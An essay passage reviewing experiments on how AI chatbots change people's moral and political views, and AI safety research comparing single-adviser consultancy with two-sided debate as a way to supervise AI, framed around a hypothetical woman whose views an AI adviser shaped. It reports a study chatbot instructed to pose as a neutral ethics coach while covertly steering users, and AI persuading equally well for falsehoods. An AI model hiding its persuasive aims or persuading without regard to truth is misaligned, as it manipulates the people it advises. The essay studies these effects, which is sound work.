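Mara found out about her dependence only because the company told her. An early experiment with ChatGPT suggests that she would have been unlikely to work it out herself. For *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending only on how they worded the question. In the published version, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, they argue that a reliable moral adviser must at least give the same advice on the same issue.

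The researchers then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one the switch or footbridge case along with one of these answers, chosen at random. People found the sacrifice more acceptable if the answer they had read was in favour of it. In the footbridge case, the majority agreed with the advice, whichever side it favoured. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed moral adviser made little difference.

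Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 per cent said they would. But the judgments participants said they would have made on their own also followed the advice. Random assignment should have made the groups alike beforehand, so many participants must have been wrong about themselves. They were a little less confident about others, with 67 per cent saying that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

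Krügel and colleagues assigned the side of the advice at random, which is a strength of the design, but their results probably overstate the effect. They analysed only the 767 people who could later identify both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid that much attention to the advice may also have been the ones it influenced most. Participants read a single answer and could not reply to it, and the researchers did not check whether its influence lasted.

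*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* makes a similar claim about awareness on weaker evidence. It infers that participants did not notice the persuasive chatbot's influence because they found it about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their minds and still like it. The chatbot did have instructions to hide its purpose. Its prompt described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it never to reveal which way it was steering the conversation.

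People are poor judges of how much their views depend on which AI adviser argued with them. Mara may feel that she would have reached her conviction anyway, but most participants in the trolley experiment felt roughly the same way. The choice blindness experiments already gave her reason to distrust this feeling.

### Larger experiments and longer delays

The moral experiments are small, and none followed people for longer than about two weeks. The experiments with larger samples and longer delays are about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted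 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Compared with that group, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

These averages understate the effect on some people. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 changes by only ten points but goes from opposing a proposal to supporting it. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

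The effect mostly wore off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals a third time. Among these people, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable.

Everyone heard the case *for* each proposal, so the experiments do not measure adviser dependence directly. If an adviser arguing the other side had been equally effective, the two advisers would have left people about 26 points apart at first and 4 points apart at the follow-up. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the debaters picked the positions they thought they could defend best. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Lin and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates. That research is closer to Mara's case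 because it involves two rival sides, but its subject is less similar, since people can change their vote without changing any of their values.

It is hard to say whether moral views would fade as much as these political ones. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the gap between the two groups after two weeks was still 59 per cent of its original size on the deontological score and 74 per cent on the utilitarian score. Nobody knows how large the gaps would have been after ten months. New cases may keep reminding people of a general principle they have accepted, while people persuaded about a housing policy may forget the figures. But few people have reason to think about trolley problems, so they may get few such reminders.

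If Mara's conviction did fade, this would bear on whether she had a settled view to begin with. People who return to their old opinion once the adviser has gone seem to have had a settled view before the conversation. Mara had no opinion, so she might only return to being undecided.

### From judgments to values

A person can change her answer to a question without changing what she cares about. She may want to please the researchers, or she may be unable to rebut an argument she doesn't really believe. If her values have changed, we would expect the change to last, affect her judgments about new cases, and make some difference to what she does.

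The people in Hong Kong do not clearly pass this test. Many became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others on the same afternoon, so they can't have become stricter or more lenient in general. Their ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently, and the chatbot's overall effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The paper points out that the chatbot was not told to argue about punishment, and that people's views on punishment do not depend only on how wrong they think an act is. But someone who had really come to think that favouring a relative is worse than she had supposed would probably want the manager punished a little more for it.

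In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the advisers' influence extended to new cases. After the dilemmas, participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they agreed with 11 policies and how likely they were to vote for each. Their adviser had never mentioned these policies, which included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The researchers then estimated how much the deontological adviser had changed these ratings through its effect on people's deontological scores. They found lower support for all 11 policies on at least one of the two measures. The largest effect was on abortion rights, where agreement fell by about half a point. The utilitarian adviser had no significant effect on any policy through people's utilitarian scores.

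This is the best evidence so far that an adviser can change something more general than an answer, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that people were randomly assigned to advisers, but the relationship between their deontological scores and their policy views was not randomized. People who refuse to sacrifice anyone in a dilemma might also oppose new policies because they are cautious by temperament. An estimate of this kind can therefore show an effect through the scores even if talking to the adviser made no overall difference to how people rated the policies.

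It is also strange for one moral principle to count against both abortion rights and torturing terrorists, and against both gun restrictions and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. They think deontological reasoning makes people worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good, so they prefer to leave things as they are. But participants may just have got into the habit of saying no. In the dilemmas, people get a high deontological score by rejecting the proposed action, and Tamura and colleagues mention research suggesting that such dilemmas partly measure a general preference for inaction.

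In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects on behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered them another £1 four and a half months later, they found no difference between the two groups, and neither gave detectably more than the control group. The AI got people to give more at the time, but it does not seem to have left them caring more about the charity.

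Mara's change of mind was more general than most of these, because she accepted a principle and began to act on it. A participant who shifts half a point on a nine-point scale has less to explain and less reason to ask whether the new rating is really her own.

### How confident the participants should be

The ceiling on a person's confidence is 1/(1 + d), where d is her adviser dependence. With the figures from the two experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the ceiling is between 0.67 and 0.78 just after the conversations and about 0.8 two weeks later. With the reversals in the trolley experiment in Japan, it is about 0.75. If these figures are typical, most people who learned that a coin picked their adviser's side would not have to return to even odds for that reason alone, although Mara does.

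These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that people start out undecided and that either side is equally easy to argue for, but most participants already leaned one way. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, people were more likely to change sides if they found a dilemma harder or, in the switch case, if they were less confident of their first answer. General trust in AI made no difference. Someone as undecided as Mara was will probably depend on her adviser more than the average participant did, and her ceiling will be lower.

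The moral experiments cannot show how close to the ceiling a person may come. The closest thing to evidence on whether advisers are more persuasive when they are right comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who used an automated system to check the factual claims in their study's political conversations. Persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and it did not seem to matter much whether the claims were true. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

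This suggests that people are not very good at resisting a bad case. If so, those an adviser convinces should be much less confident than the ceiling allows. It does not show that the AI was equally persuasive on the right and wrong sides, because whether the claims made for a policy are true does not determine whether the policy is good.

### Much stronger arguers

These experiments are a poor basis for predicting what a far more capable adviser could do. Most of the experiments on moral views used models that are now old. Krügel and colleagues collected their data three weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and Lyu and colleagues and Tamura and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o. The conversations were also short, lasting five minutes a case in Hong Kong and typically 14 minutes in the British experiments, and no participant consulted an adviser every day for a year.

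Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of their human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI average, but just over half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it afterwards. So an adviser can be more persuasive than world-champion debaters and still be much less persuasive than Mara's.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. There must be a limit to how much a person can take in, so an adviser that only produced more would eventually stop becoming more persuasive. Mara's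 question also has fewer relevant facts than a question about immigration or public health, so an adviser that relies on quoting facts may have less to use.

A much more capable adviser might also find arguments that no philosopher has thought of, or know which of two accurate descriptions of a childless future would move a particular listener. The experiments cannot show whether such abilities would make it easier to argue only for the truth or for any position. If an adviser convinced everyone when it was right but still only half of them when it was wrong, dependence would be 0.5, and a person it convinced could be 0.67 confident. If it convinced everyone in both cases, dependence would be 1 and every listener would be in Mara's position. Until now, researchers have measured how far people move. To distinguish these cases, they would also have to measure whether people move further when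 the adviser is right, using questions with checkable answers.

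## Whether hearing both sides removes the dependence

Mara could ask the company to let her talk to the adviser she would have met if the coin had landed tails. The philosopher Seyed Mohammad Yarandi argues that learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief can be a reason to inquire further in this way, even when it is not a strong enough reason to give up the belief.

### A reason to keep looking

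In one of Yarandi's examples, Jane spends two months reading historical documents in a library and concludes that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. Then she hears that somebody has planted forgeries in one of the city's more than eight hundred libraries. She doesn't have to give up her conclusion yet, but she has good reason to phone the library she used. If the receptionist says that forgeries had replaced over 90 per cent of its historical documents before Jane began, she has to give up the conclusion.

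Yarandi thinks the news about the forgery is a good reason for Jane to phone but doesn't oblige her to. Jane would be a more trustworthy source if she phoned, but if she has lost interest in Catherine, nobody can blame her for not phoning.

He sorts cases by how likely a mistake is, given what the person knows about the influence. Someone who learns that a skilled hypnotist biased him towards a philosopher's arguments is in a "doomed" case and must revise his view. A child who learned that vinegar turns litmus red because a parent promised him a toy has nothing to worry about. Between them are "gray" cases, such as Silvia's. She is a historian of medicine who finds documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague, and then a friend points out that she grew up in a communist household. She may keep her belief, but she has a reason to find out how far her upbringing affects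 her judgment, perhaps by taking psychological tests. If she can't find out, she can look for more evidence, or see whether her documents convince somebody with a different background.

Mara's case is hopeless by this standard because the company has told her that her dependence is 1. Yarandi thinks that once a person has to give up a belief, she has no worry left for further inquiry to relieve. But Mara may still want to know the answer, especially since she is giving away money based on it. The participants in the moral experiments are closer to Silvia. Their dependence was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, which allows some confidence, and none of them knows her own figure.

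Some of Yarandi's suggestions would help Mara more than others. Convincing a neutral friend would show very little, because her adviser has given her persuasive arguments, and Tails Mara could probably convince the same friend of the opposite. Looking for more evidence would mean hearing the other side. She could also test how much her view depends on who argued for it.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

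AI safety researchers have compared one-sided with two-sided advice to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and a person called the judge decides whether to accept it. This is like Mara's coin toss, but on questions that have known answers. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers.

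In an early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story after people or AI systems argued for answers using quotes from it. When people argued, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing both sides (debate) and 74 per cent after hearing only one (consultancy). When AI systems argued, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, which is no clear difference. One reason was that the AI systems of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers.

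*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used better AI advisers on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Software marked which of the advisers' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent when two debated. They did no better when they could question the debating advisers.

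The same researchers also used language models as judges and varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. So on questions like these, hearing both sides helps more as advisers become more persuasive.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They judged factual claims, for example about how well different masks work, before and after hearing from one or two AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one.

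The overall figure for one adviser hides a large effect of which side it took. Rahman and colleagues give the results separately for advisers who were right and wrong, so we can combine them:

| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 218 | 230 |
| Participant right beforehand | 62% | 61% |
| Participant right afterwards | 84% | 37% |

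Adviser dependence was therefore about 0.84 − 0.37 = 0.47. Unlike the moral experiments, these figures also show whether people are more likely to change their minds when the adviser is right. Of the participants who disagreed with the adviser at first, 75 per cent came to agree when it was right and 51 per cent when it was wrong. In the terms of the earlier calculation, s₁ is 0.84 and s₀ is 0.63. If a person starts from even odds and relies only on the fact that she ended up agreeing with the adviser, she should be about 0.57 confident in her answer, well below the ceiling of 0.68 for a dependence of 0.47.

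People who are unsure may have even less protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners had low confidence, language models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Mara was undecided, so on a factual question she would have been in the more vulnerable group.

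The newest experiment used a much stronger arguer, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50 per cent one would expect from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. It is fairer to compare the two groups' final accuracy:

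| Experiment | Right after one adviser | Right after two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human arguers | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI arguers | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% | 58% |

Except with the early AI arguers, adding a second adviser raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. But in the two newest experiments, people still got 30 to 42 per cent of judgments wrong after hearing both sides.

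Mara would be having two separate conversations, whereas advisers in a debate also answer each other. This difference may not matter much. Some researchers have given judges the case for each answer without a debate, which is called double consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate.

### Why this carries over poorly to values

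All these experiments score people against an answer key, and nobody has an answer key for whether creating happy people is valuable. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used AI systems as debaters and judge in debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, for which they point out that accuracy can't be calculated.

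The lack of an answer key affects how well debate works, as well as how well it can be measured. Debate helps people with factual questions largely because one side can show that the other has got something wrong. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on the verified quotations, because without them the debater on the wrong side could have made up a different story. Neither of Mara's advisers would have told her anything false, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

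The advisers could still expose bad inferences and unwelcome consequences. The one Mara hasn't met could point out that if every happy life is a gain, a vast population of barely happy people might be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. She may never have considered this, and it could reasonably change her mind. But she would have to decide how much it counts against her view, and she can't look that up. If nothing about her settles the matter, further debate may not bring her any closer to an answer.

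Researchers can measure dependence, unlike accuracy, without knowing the right answers. They could randomly assign people to hear one side of a moral question or both, and see how much their final views varied. No published experiment of this kind seems to have AI advisers argue both sides to human listeners. The instructions in a pilot study, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), ask people to consider counterarguments to their view of an ethical dilemma, and allow or require them to use AI while they do so. The strength of the case they consider for the other side therefore depends on the participant or the AI.

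The trolley experiment in Japan came close to re-creating Mara's situation by accident. Afterward, Tamura and colleagues told the participants that they had prepared two AI-written arguments for each dilemma, one against each possible answer. They also said that the AI had not found anyone's judgment incorrect. This was something like the company's message, but nobody asked the participants to judge the dilemmas again.

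Research on political arguments gives some idea of what a second conversation might do. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side of an issue against an AI softened their views. Others had to argue against their own side, and seeing the AI defend their real opinion so well seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering. If this holds for moral questions, Mara would do better to defend her view against an adviser who attacks it than to play devil's advocate against one who agrees with her.

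Mara could instead ask a single adviser for a balanced answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) notes that people often get just one reply to a moral question, and suggests that this reply could openly combine several moral perspectives. This would be more convenient than two hours of argument. But the adviser would choose how much space each perspective got and which one came last, and she would find it harder to notice if the adviser favoured one.

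### Which side came first

If Mara hears both advisers, the coin no longer decides which arguments she knows, but one adviser still has to go first. Let V again be the value in question. The following difference, which we can call *order dependence*, measures how much that matters:

order dependence = P(she ends up holding V, if the adviser for V goes first) − P(she ends up holding V, if the adviser for V goes second)

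The company's tests showed that either adviser would convince Mara when she was undecided, but not what would happen if she met the second after the first had convinced her. If the second adviser always changed her mind, her order dependence would be 0 − 1 = −1. If the first conversation always kept the second from changing her mind, it would be 1 − 0 = 1. In both cases, flipping a coin to decide the order would determine her view as completely as the original coin flip did.

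The best-known evidence that the order of cases affects moral views comes from professional philosophers. People tend to find it less acceptable to switch a runaway trolley towards one person if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it. Some philosophers responded to findings like this by arguing that results from untrained people show nothing about experts, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence.

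Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order in which people considered moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. The cases concerned issues such as the doctrine of double effect, under which it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Philosophers who had all considered the same cases therefore differed over a principle partly because they had seen the cases in a different order.

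In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario. This did not reduce the effect. A draft of the study, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, also reports that the effects were no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or expertise in it.

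These experiments changed the order of *cases*, and nobody argued with the participants. An adviser who speaks second, unlike a second case, can reply to what came before. The results still count against the idea that Mara will be free of such influences once she has considered everything, since these philosophers had considered everything too. They also suggest that feeling sure your opinion is stable doesn't protect you much.

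It is hard to predict whether speaking first or second would help an adviser more. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that their AI judge favoured the second speaker in debates where one side spoke after the other. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that people judging detective stories were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

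### A test Mara could run on herself

Mara can't measure her order dependence exactly, because she would have to hear both sides for the first time twice. She can get a rough idea, though, as follows:

1. Before talking to anyone, she writes down how confident she is, from 0 to 100, that creating happy people is good in itself. She adds her reasons and what would change her mind. She also answers a related question that she will ask the advisers not to discuss, such as whether it would be bad if humanity peacefully died out because nobody wanted children.
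2. She spends an hour with an adviser who argues against her view and then an hour with one who argues for it, and writes down a number after each. Both advisers have the same word limit, since much of AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes.
3. She waits a month and gives another number without looking at her notes.
4. She repeats the last two steps with fresh advisers, who know nothing of the earlier conversations and speak in the opposite order.
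5. She compares the results, including her answers to the related question, which she gives again at the end of each month.

Suppose she gets these numbers:

| Order of advisers | Before | After the first adviser | After the second adviser | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, then for | 85 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| For, then against | 60 | 75 | 35 | 45 |

Straight after the conversations, her confidence was 35 points higher when the adviser in favour had spoken last. A month later, the gap had shrunk to 15 points, so much of the last speaker's advantage had worn off. Both months left her well below the 85 she started with. Most likely, the 85 came from having heard only one side and she is now roughly undecided, which matches the result of the coin calculation.

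If she had ended both months at about 80, her view would have held up against a good opponent in either order. That would address the worry about the coin, because she would have some evidence that the other adviser could not have talked her out of it. It would be weaker evidence that the view is correct, since low dependence alone does not justify confidence.

Two runs can also agree by luck. If Mara's final answer depended on her mood and was equally likely to favour either side, two independent runs would favour the same side half the time. Four would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Two matching results are therefore weak evidence, especially if both are close to 50.

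The test may do more to make the view her own than to give her confidence that it is right. The company hid the coin toss from her the first time, but now she would choose the advisers, know which side each was on and decide when she had heard enough. A view she still held afterwards would owe more to her own judgment.

### What agreement between runs can miss

Matching results from the two orders are less reassuring if one side always has the better advocate, because a brilliant adviser could win Mara over whether it spoke first or second. Asking the same AI model to argue both sides doesn't guarantee a fair contest. Before their debates on moral questions, Carro and colleagues measured which side each model favoured by asking it the same questions several times. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured, but another model rated their arguments for the other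 side as better written. Mara therefore can't correct for the difference by picking the better-written case.

Her advisers may also share a bias. The same study compared four models from three companies and found that they consistently put the law first when keeping a promise would have meant breaking it. If Mara replaced her advisers with ones from another company, both new ones might still argue more persuasively for the same side as before, and she would mistake the result for independent confirmation. Two opposed advisers can also share an assumption that neither has any reason to challenge. Both of hers might assume that the value of a life depends only on how happy it is, and their debates would never bring this up.

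Mara's two advisers give her only two options. Perhaps creating people is good only if their lives would be much better than barely worth living, in which case both advisers are wrong. Experiments tend to share this limitation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) looks for dilemmas with two options, each favoured by one of two opposed values. This makes the results easier to interpret, but many moral questions don't take that form. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes that people should talk to several AI personas at once and be able to adjust how many there are and how much they differ. Mara could add a third adviser who argues only that the other two have overlooked something, but she could then hear the advisers in six possible orders instead of two, and the order might affect what she concludes.

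Memory is the hardest problem to fix. By the second run, Mara knows both cases and remembers what she decided. She may repeat her earlier answer to be consistent, which would make her look more settled than she is, or she may be bored by an argument that once impressed her. Fresh advisers and a month's delay help, but they can't make her undecided again. Her answers about humanity dying out are a partial check, because she can't copy them from a conversation that never covered the subject. Carro and colleagues used a similar check in 2026, questioning some people about a part of the topic they had not heard debated. Those people were right 58 per cent of the time, which was nearly the same as for people questioned about the part they had heard, but not clearly better than guessing.

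Mara can't hear the arguments fresh, but she could ask ten friends who have never thought about the question to talk to both advisers, with a coin toss deciding the order for each friend. They should write down their answers before discussing them. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups that voted independently after a debate were right more often than individuals, and discussion afterwards did not make them more accurate. If most of her friends agreed with whichever adviser they heard last, Mara would have good reason to suspect that she would have done the same.
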